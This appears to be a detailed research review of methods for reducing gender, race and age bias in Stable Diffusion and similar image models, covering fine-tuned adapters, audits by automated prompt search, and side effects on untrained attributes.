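The joint adapter leaves some bias even on the template it was trained on, though much less than the base model has. With only 60 images per occupation, a perfectly balanced generator would have an average gender score of 0.10. One occupation could easily score 0.16 by chance, but chance would almost never produce the adapter's average of 0.16 over 50 occupations. The test is also too small to certify any single occupation as fair by Friedrich and colleagues' margin, which allows a gender score of up to 0.08, because even a perfectly balanced generator would score higher than that on average.

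The joint adapter has a lower gender score than the adapter trained on gender alone, which is surprising because it has more to correct. But the joint run also had more iterations and larger batches, accepted targets with a confidence of 60%, put a tenth of the weight on realistic faces, and used a classifier trained on FairFace instead of CelebA. Any of these differences could explain the lower score, so it isn't good evidence that correcting two attributes at once helps with each of them.

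The correction doesn't seem to need many trained parameters. Training only five extra vectors at the start of the prompt, with no LoRA adapter, gave a gender score of 0.24, so a fixed addition to the prompt can evidently achieve most of the improvement on this template. However, the images were less similar to the base model's, with a CLIP similarity of 0.70 compared with 0.77 for the text-encoder adapter.

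### Other methods and outside tests

Shen and colleagues ran four earlier methods on the same test. Ethical Intervention adds to the prompt a sentence about who can hold the job. The method debiasVL removes gender or race directions from the text encoder's output. Concept Algebra does something similar to the U-Net's noise estimates, and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) rewrites cross-attention weights with a formula.

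| Method | Gender score when correcting gender | Race score when correcting race | Gender and race scores when correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.67 and 0.42 |
| Text-encoder adapter | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.16 and 0.09 |
| Concept Algebra | 0.47 | not reported | not reported |
| Ethical Intervention | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.55 and 0.35 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.72 and 0.36 |
| debiasVL | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.99 and 0.47 |

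The adapter scores far better than the other methods, but its training also matched the test most closely. It trained on 1,000 occupations in the test's exact wording, while UCE used 37 occupations and two shorter templates. Wording can change the result: with "A photo of a {occupation}." and the 1,000 training occupations, debiasVL lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's gender score from 0.61 to 0.38, but with the longer template it raised the score from 0.67 to 0.98. The table is therefore better evidence that the adapter works on its own template than that its method is better in general. The adapter also scores lower than the base model on other kinds of prompt, but the improvement is smaller.

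Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested Shen and colleagues' method on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *FairGen*, which proposes a competing method. They used the same template to generate 100 images for each of 100 occupations, then measured the distance between the target shares and a classifier's average output. Shen and colleagues' method reduced this distance from 0.424 to 0.165 for gender and from 0.384 to 0.220 for race. The gender distances correspond to about 80% of one gender before and 62% after, close to the change that Shen and colleagues found on version 1.5.

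That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues seem to have pooled the occupations, which lets opposite skews cancel. Their own method, which trains a separate adapter for each group and picks one at random for every image, got a gender distance of 0.003. If they had measured each occupation separately and averaged the results, chance alone would have produced a distance of about 0.06.

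The scores also depend on the guidance scale, a setting that users often change. At each denoising step, Stable Diffusion estimates the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two. A higher guidance scale exaggerates it more, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated faces for 33 occupations at five scales from 2.5 to 12.5, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Shen and colleagues' correction, which was fitted at the default scale of 7.5. Across the five scales, the gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women averaged 19.3 percentage points.

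Part of this range is chance, because shares vary between batches. But when Kim and colleagues replaced the empty prompt with one adjusted for each occupation, the range fell to 9.4 points, so about half of it came from the way guidance works. This is consistent with the adapter's training, which adjusts prompt vectors to balance the genders at a particular level of prompt influence. Changing the guidance scale changes that influence, so a score of 0.23 at the default setting may not hold at another.

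### Choosing what counts as fair

The alignment loss can use any target distribution, not only equal shares. Shen and colleagues argue that users should be able to choose the distribution, because ideas of fairness differ and absolute equality may not always be best. To demonstrate this, they trained an adapter to produce 75% young and 25% old people for every occupation, while balancing gender and race. They counted people up to about 39 as young.

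Whether a batch needs correction depends on the target distribution. Suppose five of six faces look young and one looks old. With a 50/50 target, the loss would push one of the young faces towards looking old, just as it pushed face E towards looking female. With a 75/25 target and the 70% confidence threshold that the researchers used for age, it wouldn't push any face to change. The old face would keep its target of "old", and the young faces would either have a target of "young" or drop out of the loss.

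On average, 20.2% of the people in the base model's images were old, compared with 24.8% in the tuned model's. Individual occupations changed much more. For example, every senator the base model drew was old, and its share of old people had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across occupations. Tuning reduced this to 9 points and brought most occupations close to 25%. The gender and race scores stayed at 0.15 and 0.09.

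An overall 75/25 age split could still contain a stereotype, such as young white women alongside old Black men, because the right total doesn't ensure that each group has the same mix of ages. The training therefore applies the age target separately within each combination of gender and race.

The usual bias score doesn't show whether this adapter succeeded. An adapter that hits a 75/25 target exactly scores 0.50, which would look like serious bias if the target were an equal split. The right measure is the distance from the chosen target, which can be large. When Jiang and colleagues asked for 20% men and 80% women, Shen and colleagues' method reduced the share of men from about 80% to 47%, which is nearly balanced but far from the requested 20%.

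The list of groups is also a choice. Shen and colleagues merged White, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group, with a target share of 25%, because their classifiers had trouble telling some of FairFace's race categories apart. If everyone in that group were white, the race score could still be zero. The researchers also acknowledge that their categories leave out non-binary people and people of mixed race, and that defining groups by face may marginalize people with atypical features.

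## How far the correction carries to other prompts

Shen and colleagues' joint adapter cut the gender and race bias scores by more than three quarters on occupations outside its training set, but the test prompts used the same sentence template as the training prompts. Few people ask for "a photo of the face of a carpenter, a person", so if the correction depends on that wording, most users will still get skewed images.

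### Moving away from the template

Shen and colleagues tried the joint adapter on three other kinds of prompt. The first, which is closest to the training template, asks for more than one person, as in "A photo of the faces of two {occupation}, two people". The second is a set of 40 captions from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, that add styles and settings, as in "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." The third is a set of 19 prompts by real users, for which the researchers give no bias scores.

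The table shows the average scores before and after tuning, and how far each one fell. For images with several people, the scores are based only on the largest face.

| Test prompts | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| New occupations, training template | 0.67 to 0.16 (76%) | 0.42 to 0.09 (79%) | 0.21 to 0.06 (71%) |
| Two people | 0.46 to 0.26 (43%) | 0.45 to 0.14 (69%) | 0.21 to 0.09 (57%) |
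| Three people | 0.48 to 0.26 (46%) | 0.44 to 0.16 (64%) | 0.21 to 0.09 (57%) |
| 40 captions | 0.60 to 0.32 (47%) | 0.39 to 0.30 (23%) | 0.19 to 0.14 (26%) |

None of the averages rose, so on the whole these tests showed that some bias remained, not that it moved elsewhere. A few captions could still have got worse without raising an average.

The gender correction is about as strong on captions as on the template, but it weakens once there are two people in the picture. The race correction mostly holds with more people but is much weaker on captions. Assuming that one race group dominates and the other three share the rest equally, the dominant group's share would fall from 88% to 39% on the template, but only from 84% to 70% on captions.

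Training corrected only the largest face in each image, but the other faces don't seem to have stayed skewed. When every face was counted, the tuned model's gender bias score was 0.18 for two people and 0.16 for three, lower than for the largest face alone. Part of that difference is probably because chance skews the score less when more faces are counted. Another possible reason is that many images show a man and a woman, with one gender usually closer to the camera.

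The captions are an imperfect test. Five are about wedding photographers, and the largest face in a wedding picture may well be the bride's rather than the photographer's. Another five are about models, one of them in an "elegant dress", which strongly suggests a woman, so an even gender split isn't the obvious target for that prompt. Some captions may also be easier than they look, because philosophers and bartenders could have been among the 1,000 training occupations. Shen and colleagues describe the philosopher caption as new in style and one about a bartender as new in context, but they don't describe either occupation as new.

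Hints in the wording don't explain everything. The philosopher prompt names no nationality or gender, yet its gender score fell from 0.80 to 0.23 while its race score fell only from 0.45 to 0.31. Gender results also varied a lot between captions. The score for a chef leaning on a table fell from 0.84 to 0.03, which is almost an even split, but the score for "portrait of a flamenco dancer" fell only from 0.76 to 0.59.

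The adapter still beat the other methods on the captions, but by less. Its race score was 0.26 lower than the next best method's on the template (0.09 against 0.35), but only 0.06 lower on the captions (0.30 against 0.36 for UCE). Most of its advantage in correcting race was therefore specific to the template.

### Prompts by real users

The 19 user prompts are a random sample from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from Stable Diffusion's Discord server. Shen and colleagues used paired seeds to generate six images per prompt with each model, then compared the images by eye. They found that the tuned model's images closely resembled the base model's.

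This was mainly a check that the adapter doesn't damage unrelated images. It could hardly have detected gender bias, because only one prompt clearly leaves a person's gender open. Five of the others name celebrities, and the rest include a dinosaur in New York and a squirrel in the style of the Mona Lisa. *LightFair* (2025) describes a similar check of another correction method on 16 user prompts, with almost identical images before and after. That is a good result for a prompt about a sunflower, but for one about an unspecified person it would mean that the old skew was still there.

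One user prompt, which begins "A beautiful painting of woman", provided evidence about race. Shen and colleagues generated 36 images from it with each model. The tuned model still drew women, as the prompt specified, and more of them were Asian than before, but there was no similar increase in Black or Indian women. The researchers concluded that generalization was "somewhat limited" and recommended training on a wider range of prompts.

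We might not detect this kind of partial correction from the race score alone. If every woman were white before tuning and a third were Asian afterwards, the score would fall from 0.50 to 0.39. That 22% drop is close to the 23% on the captions, even though two of the four groups never appear. We would need each group's share to know whether the captions improved in the same lopsided way.

### Training on more kinds of prompt

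Shen and colleagues then trained an adapter on four classes of prompt at once: the occupation template, "a person playing {sport}", occupations with an artistic style or a setting, and descriptions of people such as "person standing on rocky cliff". They tested it on new prompts from the same four classes.

| Class | Training prompts | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
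| Occupations | 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.23 | 0.42 to 0.10 | 0.21 to 0.07 |
| Sports | 250 | 0.56 to 0.37 | 0.38 to 0.11 | 0.19 to 0.08 |
| Occupations with style or context | 150 | 0.41 to 0.31 | 0.37 to 0.19 | 0.18 to 0.11 |
| Personal descriptors | 40 | 0.37 to 0.18 | 0.36 to 0.13 | 0.17 to 0.07 |

Every score fell, and race improved a great deal in all four classes. Gender improved much less for sports (34%) and styled occupations (24%). The wider training may also have made some results worse. On the original template, the gender score was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the adapter trained only on occupations, and the researchers noticed more faces that blended male and female features.

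These results are good evidence for wider coverage, but they don't show that the adapter learned a general correction, because it had trained on every class in the test. Some of the test prompts were also very close to training prompts. The training set included concept art of a scientist in the style of the artist Jama Jurabaev, and the test set had several more scientists in the same style.

Shen and colleagues don't report how the occupation-only adapter scores on the sports and descriptor prompts. If it did nearly as well as the adapter trained on those prompts too, the extra prompts would have contributed little, and the correction would be more general than it looks. They also don't report a more direct check, which would be to leave one class out of training and test on it.

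### Testing on prompts outside the training class

Two groups came closer to such a check in 2026, using LoRA adapters and reinforcement learning. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewarded the model for producing people from groups that were rare in the current batch. The 10,000 training prompts described a person without mentioning any character trait, and the test prompts added one of nine words, such as "professional", "gentle" or "poor".

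The score measures how evenly the images were spread across gender, age and race groups, with 1 meaning equal shares. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it rose from 0.67 to 0.86 for prompts without a trait and from 0.69 to 0.78 on average for prompts with one. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the corresponding increases were from 0.73 to 0.82 and from 0.58 to 0.70. The correction clearly carried over to words that were absent from the training prompts. But the test prompts came from the same family of templates, so they differed little from the training prompts, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 the gain was still only about half as large for prompts with a trait.

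A bigger change of wording weakens the correction more. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 prompts that begin "a photo of the face of a person". They tested it on 200 occupations, first with the template that Shen and colleagues used and then with three others. Their fairness score is 1 if the images are split equally among five race groups and 0 if they all show one group.

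| Template | Base model | Tuned model | Share of the gap to 1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person | 0.49 | 0.77 | 55% |
| a professional headshot of a {occupation} | 0.33 | 0.45 | 17% |
| a portrait of a {occupation} | 0.46 | 0.57 | 21% |
| a candid photo of a {occupation} at work | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |

Every row uses the same occupations, so the wording must account for the difference. The results for the last three templates come from single training runs, but the pattern is much like the one in Shen and colleagues' captions, even though the model here is newer and the training method is different. Race improves with every wording, and by far the most with the wording closest to the training prompts.

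### A correction that pushes the wrong way

Onoda and colleagues also found a case in which the correction worsened the overall gender balance on other prompts. They trained FLUX.1-dev to balance gender, again using prompts about an unspecified person. For a sample of those prompts, 91% of the base model's images showed women, so training pushed the model towards men. But on the occupation prompts, 65% of the base model's images already showed men.

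On prompts outside the training set, Onoda and colleagues' own method left the overall share of men at 65%. They also trained a second adapter, with a reward modeled on the one in *HoloFair*, and it raised the share to 71%. By this measure, the second adapter displaced the bias, because it left the model further from an even split than the base model.

The results for single occupations are less clear. The second adapter also raised the percentage of occupations with both men and women among their 16 images, from 52% to 57%. It could have added men to occupations that used to show only women, which would be an improvement for those occupations even as the overall share became more lopsided. The average of the per-occupation bias scores would show whether bias within occupations fell overall, but the researchers don't report it.

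When Onoda and colleagues trained on 200 occupations instead and tested on different ones, both methods brought the overall share closer to even. They conclude that the gain carries over if the training prompts are skewed in the same direction as the test prompts.

Shen and colleagues' adapter must have moved different occupations in opposite directions to lower the average score as much as it did. Their test occupations were close to balanced overall, but some skewed strongly towards men and others towards women. Pushing them all towards women would have helped with repairers but made other occupations worse. The adapter probably learned to push both ways from its training occupations, whereas training on prompts that nearly all produce women wouldn't teach a model when to push towards women.

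### debiasVL and the choice of template

Methods other than LoRA can also be sensitive to wording. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) introduced debiasVL as an effective way to reduce bias without training. The method projects bias directions out of the text encoder's output. Shen and colleagues tested it with two models and two templates, computing the projection from either the 80 occupations in the original experiments or their own list of 1,000. The table gives the gender scores on their 50 test occupations.

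| Model and template | Base model | Projection from 80 occupations | Projection from 1,000 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, "A photo of a {occupation}." | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, longer template | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, "A photo of a {occupation}." | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, longer template | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

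In four of the eight cases, the method made the skew worse. A score of 0.99 means that nearly every occupation came out as all men or all women. On version 1.5, the method helped only with the short template and the 1,000-occupation list. The occupation list also mattered. With the short template, switching from 80 to 1,000 occupations improved the result on version 1.5 but worsened it on version 2.1.

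These swings probably occur because debiasVL uses no images. It removes a direction from the prompt's vectors without testing how the change affects the U-Net's output. Shen and colleagues' training method generates images and adjusts the adapter when their balance is too far off. This check covers only the training prompts, but it may help explain why their adapter's correction weakened on the captions, while debiasVL raised the captions' gender score from 0.60 to 0.84.

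Methods that don't train the generator can generalize better to new prompts. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) describes a method that uses CLIP to steer denoising as the image forms. The method improved every fairness measure on a prompt template that the main experiments hadn't used.

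## Searching for prompts that still skew a corrected model

Researchers chose the prompts for all of these tests in advance, so they could only find bias where they had thought to look. Plitsis and colleagues wrote a program, Bias-Guided Prompt Search (BGPS), that automatically looks for prompts that skew a model's images. They posted the method in December 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The Arizona State search could only choose among 27 combinations of words, whereas BGPS writes whole sentences, such as one about a hipster barista in a plaid shirt.

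The researchers ran the search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without the adapter from Shen and colleagues. Even with the adapter, the search found ordinary-looking prompts that produced about three men for every woman.

### How the search writes a prompt

The text comes from Mistral 7B, a language model. The researchers told it to write one sentence describing a photo of a person, without mentioning gender or using gendered pronouns. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks a likely one. BGPS also considers how each possible token would affect the images, and gives every unfinished prompt a score:

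J(a, s) = log P(s) + λ log( (1/K) Σᵢ P(A = a | noiseᵢ, s) )

Here s is the prompt so far, and a is the group that the search is meant to make more common in the images, such as men. P(s) is the probability that the language model assigns to s. The second term is the average probability that an image shows group a, taken over K images made from different starting noise. Without this averaging, a prompt could score well because one draw of noise happened to produce a man. The researchers used K = 10.

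The number λ sets how much skew counts relative to natural wording. If a new word doubles the average probability of a man, then with λ = 10 it raises the score as long as it makes the text less than about 1,000 times less likely. With λ = 100, the limit rises to about 10³⁰ times, so the likelihood term hardly affects the ranking. The text stays readable mainly because the search is limited to tokens to which the language model assigns a fairly high probability.

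The program uses beam search, which develops several unfinished prompts side by side:

1. It starts from a fixed opening, such as "A photo of a person working as a", and draws the first new tokens at random from the language model's full distribution. Each run therefore heads in a different direction.
2. At each later step it has ten unfinished prompts. It lists the 200 likeliest one-token extensions and samples 100 of them.
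3. For each of the 100, Stable Diffusion starts ten images and stops halfway, after 25 of 50 denoising steps. Small linear classifiers estimate the person's gender from the activity in the U-Net's middle layer.
4. It keeps the ten extensions with the highest scores and repeats the process until the sentences end or reach 20 tokens. The result is the prompt with the best score.

This takes a lot of computation. Each step needs 1,000 half-finished images, so one prompt can need up to 20,000.

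The small classifiers come from *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025). They were trained on images that the base model generated from prompts naming the group, such as "a male old Indian person". They were not trained on the tuned model's images, so they may guide the search less well on that model. If so, the search would make the tuned model look fairer than it is.

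### What the audit found for men

Plitsis and colleagues compared four sets of prompts: the test templates from Shen and colleagues, prompts Mistral wrote with no search, prompts Mistral wrote when asked for ones that would subtly favor men but appear neutral, and prompts from BGPS with λ = 100. They generated 100 prompts for each condition that involved the language model, removed those that revealed the person's gender, and made ten new images from each remaining prompt. Separate image classifiers then counted the men and women, so a prompt couldn't do well just by exploiting an error in the classifiers that guided the search.

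| Prompts | Men in the base model's images | Men in the tuned model's images |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation templates | 53% | 49% |
| Plain language-model prompts | 69% | 59% |
| Prompts written to be biased | 85% | 73% |
| Prompts found by BGPS | 91% | 76% |

Opposite skews cancel out in the template figures. This matters less for the last two rows, because all their prompts are meant to push the model towards men.

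The correction was less effective on more skewed prompts. On plain prompts, the male share's excess over 50% fell by about half, from 19 percentage points to 9. On the prompts written to be biased and those found by the search, it fell by only about a third.

The plain prompts may matter most for ordinary users, because they were not found by search or written to provoke bias. On these prompts, 59% of the tuned model's images showed men, a skew that did not show up in the template results.

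The benefit of BGPS's search over simply asking the language model for biased prompts is less clear, because it changed a lot between versions of the paper. In the later version, asking produced 73% men from the tuned model, almost as many as the search did. In an earlier version, asking produced 67% men from the base model and 66% from the tuned model, compared with 92% and 79% for the search.

The 76% figure also depends on the settings. With λ = 10, the search got 66% men from the tuned model. With λ = 100, varying the number of images per candidate from 1 to 20 gave between 71% and 79%. Replacing Mistral with other language models gave 66% (Qwen3 8B) and 68% (Llama 3.2 1B). All the variants got more men than women from the tuned model, but some found much less skew than the main experiment. These variants come from the earlier version, which counted prompts that mentioned gender.

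That filter matters because a search for prompts that produce images of men can succeed by simply mentioning a man. In the earlier version, 17% of the searched prompts for the base model and 22% of those for the tuned model mentioned gender despite the instructions. The researchers also tested PEZ, a method that adjusts the prompt's words using gradients. With PEZ prompts, 78% of the people the tuned model generated were men, but 94% of the prompts mentioned gender, and many were nonsense, such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody". The researchers compared readability using perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for another language model to predict. It was about 2,700 for the PEZ prompts and 90 for the BGPS prompts, close to the 96 for the occupation templates.

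A readable prompt without gendered words can still hint at gender. One published example describes an engineer serving cake in a red dress with a pearl. Most people would expect a woman in that picture, so it isn't obvious that the model should generate men and women equally often. The search can also choose the occupation, and two of the published prompts that skew toward men describe a mechanic and a sports coach. Some of the 91% therefore reflects familiar job stereotypes, which the occupation templates already test.

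### Searching for women

The search can also target prompts that produce women. In the base model, it raised the share of women from 27% with plain prompts to 66%. In the tuned model, it raised the share only from 36% to 42%, still short of a majority.

Together, the two searches give a rough measure of how far wording can move each model. The base model ranged from 91% men on one set of prompts to at most 34% on the other, a range of at least 57 points. For the tuned model the range was at least 18 points, from 76% to at most 58%. (The male share is "at most" these figures because some images seem to have no face that the classifier can count.)

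The narrower range suggests that the adapter made gender less sensitive to wording, but the range would also narrow if the search worked less well on the tuned model. The male search clearly still worked there, raising the share of men from 59% to 76%. It is less clear that the female search did, since the share of women was 42% with both λ = 10 and λ = 100.

### Searching by race

Parity is 25% for each of the four race groups. The "white" group again includes Middle Eastern and Latino people. The last row below gives the result of a separate search for each group.

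| Prompts | White, base | White, tuned | Black, base | Black, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation templates | 77% | 28% | 10% | 23% |
| Plain language-model prompts | 75% | 48% | 6% | 16% |
| Prompts written to be biased | 64% | 41% | 9% | 14% |
| Prompts found by BGPS | 82% | 40% | 32% | 19% |

The adapter brought both groups close to parity on the templates, but on plain prompts the white share was still almost twice the parity level and the Black share was well below it. This agrees with the results on web captions, where the race correction also weakened much more than the gender correction.

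The search for white-skewed prompts was meant to raise the share of white people in the tuned model's images, but the share was 40%, lower than the 48% from plain prompts with no search. Plitsis and colleagues don't explain this. The 95% confidence intervals are about four points either way, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The search evidently had very little influence on race in the tuned model. Raising λ from 10 to 100 lowered the white share from 41% to 40% and raised the Black share from 17% to 19%. In the base model, the same change raised the Black share from 7% to 32%. This could be partly because the classifiers were trained only on the base model's images. That would explain why the search failed to raise the white share in the tuned model, but not why it was lower than with plain prompts.

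The drop may have occurred because the search and the evaluation define "white" differently. The classifiers that guide the search were trained on images of people described as white, whereas the evaluation also counts Middle Eastern and Latino faces as white. If the search steered away from those faces, it could lower the share it was meant to raise. The plain prompts may also have produced an unusually high white share by chance, since the three other sets written by the language model all gave 40% or 41%. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

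The tuned model can produce more skewed results than 40%, since the PEZ prompts gave 59% white people. Those prompts are gibberish that nobody would type, but only about 13% of them mentioned race. When BGPS finds little skew, the search may have missed prompts that produce more.

### How extra words change the images

Describing someone's mood or equipment in a prompt can change the gender balance of the images even when the occupation stays the same. Plitsis and colleagues report that adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the male share of the base model's images from 65% to 95%. For an artist, "focusing intently" raised it from 58% to 79%, while "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women.

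These are selected examples, and the average effect is smaller. The researchers kept six occupations fixed and used the search to generate only the rest of the sentence. The table compares the results with plain continuations by the language model.

| Occupation | Men, plain | Men, search for men | Women, plain | Women, search for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | 62% | 77% | 34% | 70% |
| Doctor | 67% | 82% | 33% | 78% |
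| Engineer | 73% | 84% | 21% | 68% |
| Librarian | 53% | 75% | 39% | 75% |
| Nurse | 40% | 61% | 52% | 87% |
| Scientist | 69% | 83% | 29% | 64% |

For each of these occupations, the search could find prompts that produced a clear majority of men and others that produced a clear majority of women. Changing only the wording moved the results for doctors from 82% men to 78% women. A test that uses one sentence per occupation therefore measures the skew for that sentence, and a different sentence about the same occupation can give a very different result.

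The modifiers fit familiar stereotypes. Prompts that skewed male often described the person thinking hard, and prompts that skewed female described warmth, appearance or clothes. According to Plitsis and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 associates "thoughtful" with men and "friendly" with women. They ranked each word by comparing the average share of men in images from prompts that contain it with the average for prompts that don't. This method can't fully separate a word's effect from the effects of the words around it. For example, if "focusing" appears mostly in prompts about engineers, it will be ranked as a male-skewing word even if it has no effect on the images.

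Pairs of nearly identical prompts are better for isolating the effect of one word, and two of the published prompts come close to being such a pair. Both describe a medical professional in a lab coat at a modern hospital, but one mentions a stethoscope and the other a clipboard. Men made up 67% of the people in the stethoscope images and 30% in the clipboard images. With ten images per prompt, this probably means six men out of nine countable faces and three out of ten, a difference that chance could easily produce. Generating more images from the same starting noise would settle the question and take little compute.

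The adapter doesn't remove this sensitivity to wording. In the researchers' sample images from the tuned model, a "bespectacled scientist" among beakers and complex equipment was always a man, while a "futuristic lab scientist" in a lab coat and goggles was always a woman. A few images can't give reliable percentages, but they show how an occupation that looks balanced on one template can skew strongly in opposite directions in other prompts.

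Searched prompts also skew the results when they name no occupation. Plain prompts for a person in a specific context gave 35% men and 35% women, while searched prompts gave 80% men or 69% women, depending on which gender the search targeted. The method also worked on SDXL, a larger model, where it raised the male share from 61% to as much as 93%.

### Bias that remained, and bias that may have moved

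In the male-directed tests with Mistral, the tuned model's images had a lower share of men than the base model's for every set of prompts. Where the share was still above half, the remaining skew is residual bias. Those averages show no sign of displacement.

On plain prompts from the other two language models, the male share rose from the base model to the tuned model, from 55% to 57% with Qwen and from 53% to 59% with Llama. The base and tuned models seem to have been given the same prompts, because the perplexity of the two sets is identical. If the rises are real, the adapter made the overall balance worse on those prompts. But the confidence intervals are five or six points either way, so chance could explain both results. The shares are also pooled across prompts, so the skew of a typical prompt could still have fallen.

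The comparison is weaker for the searched prompts because BGPS wrote a separate set for each model. For example, the tuned model might produce 80% men on one of its prompts. If the base model produced 90% on the same prompt, the adapter would have helped, but if it produced 55%, the bias would have been displaced. Plitsis and colleagues don't report testing each model on the prompts found for the other.

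The search results therefore show only that the most male-skewed prompts BGPS found for the tuned model were less skewed than those it found for the base model. A better search might find more skewed prompts for either model.

### A correction that overshoots

Plitsis and colleagues also audited DiffLens, the method for which Shi and colleagues had trained the small classifiers. DiffLens changes the U-Net's internal activations while the model generates an image, rather than training a LoRA adapter.

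DiffLens uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates the activity of the U-Net's middle layer into 5,120 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is meant to represent one recognizable thing, such as short hair or a mustache. The method estimates how strongly each feature affects the classifier's output and selects those with the largest effect. During generation, it multiplies the selected gender features by a fixed factor of 1.4 to 1.5 and adds the resulting change back into the U-Net.

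Shi and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion with only four occupations: doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist. The average gender split was about 90/10 in the base model and about 53/47 with their method. The adapter from Shen and colleagues did almost exactly as well in the same test.

On the larger set of occupation templates, the adapter's images were 49% male, compared with 31% for DiffLens and 53% for the base model. DiffLens therefore left the overall balance much further from an even split than the base model did. A fixed factor that suits four occupations may be too strong for others, or for a template with different wording. The adapter, by contrast, was trained on 1,000 occupations.

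However, DiffLens could have produced a male share of 31% and still made the typical occupation less biased. If every occupation had exactly 31% men, the average bias score would be 0.38, well below the base model's 0.67. The correction would have replaced strong skews in both directions with a milder skew towards women. The audit reports only pooled shares for DiffLens, so we can't tell how close this is to what happened.

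DiffLens also overshot on race. It multiplied the features for Black people by 5 and those for Asian and Indian people by 1.5, and left those for white people unchanged. On the templates, the Black share rose from 10% to 40%, well above parity, while the white share fell from 77% to 46%. The combined share of Asian and Indian people barely changed, from 13% to about 14%.

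## Side effects on other attributes, image quality and the classifier's verdict

An adapter that balances gender may also change the race or age of the people in the pictures, or make the pictures worse. Shen and colleagues measured some of these side effects and found others by looking at the images. Later studies of other correction methods help explain the causes.

### Attributes left out of the training

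Shen and colleagues trained separate adapters for gender, for race, for both, and for both plus age. The table shows average bias scores on their 50 test occupations and the share of old faces where they measured it.

| Adapter trained for | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined | Old faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 20.2% |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 | not reported |
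| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 | not reported |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 14.7% |
| Gender, race and age | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 24.8% |

Three of these changes could be displacement. The gender adapter raised the race score slightly, which would mean about 91% of faces were in the dominant race group instead of 88%. The race adapter raised the gender score, with the split going from about 83/17 to about 87/13. The joint adapter reduced the number of old people by about a quarter.

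All three changes are small compared with the differences between occupations. The standard deviation across occupations in the base model is 0.06 for the race score, 0.29 for the gender score and 26 percentage points for the share of old faces. That comparison is strict, though, because an average over 50 occupations varies about seven times less than the result for one. Even so, if we treat the scores before and after tuning as unrelated, the changes are 1.7, 1.2 and 1.1 times their standard errors, and researchers usually look for a ratio of at least 2. Comparing each occupation with itself before and after tuning would be a more sensitive test, but Shen and colleagues don't report one.

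The same calculation does detect displacement by debiasVL, which removes directions from the text encoder's output. When Shen and colleagues used it to correct race, the gender score rose from 0.67 to 0.84, about 3.5 standard errors. When they corrected gender, the race score rose from 0.42 to 0.49, about 7 standard errors. The LoRA adapters had no comparable effect.

The gender adapter's combined score barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.20, although gender balance improved a lot. We would expect this if the adapter replaced many of the white men with white women. Black, Asian and Indian people remained rare, so most of the eight combined groups were still nearly empty.

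The drop in old faces is harder to explain. Adding women could lower the share of old faces if the base model draws women younger than men. But the adapter also replaced women with men in other occupations, and the overall share of men fell only from 53% to 49% in the audit by Plitsis and colleagues. If 30% of the men and 9% of the women were old in every occupation, that change would lower the share of old faces by about one point, not five and a half. The age gap may be wider in occupations that used to show mostly old men, such as senator, or the change in race may have contributed. Counting old faces separately for each gender and race would help test these explanations.

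Adding age to the training target solved this problem without making gender or race worse. This approach works well for side effects that researchers anticipate and can classify. It may not work equally well for every attribute, since Shi and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning method worked well for gender and race but less well for age when they used three age groups.

### Why correcting one attribute can skew another

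Image models learn attributes in combination, so changing one often changes others. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, to generate images of tennis players. When the prompt didn't mention race, 51% of the images showed women. The share was 56% when the prompt specified white players, 40% for Black players, 35% for East Asian players and 22% for South Asian players.

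Suppose someone balances race by adding each of these four labels to a quarter of the prompts. The share of women would fall to 38%, the average of the four figures, and the gender score would rise from 0.02 to 0.23. A prompt that used to produce an almost even gender split would now produce mostly men.

A LoRA adapter works with the same learned associations as words added to the prompt. If training moves the vectors for "tennis player" closer to those for "South Asian tennis player", the model could also generate more men. The joint adapter is partly protected against this because its training also penalizes gender skew.

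*Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) measured how correcting one attribute affects others, using 26 occupations and eight attributes: gender, age, ethnicity, body type, disability, clothing, emotion and setting. The study corrected each attribute in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ITI-GEN, which adds learned tokens to the prompt. In 29.4% of attribute pairs, correcting one attribute made the other less balanced.

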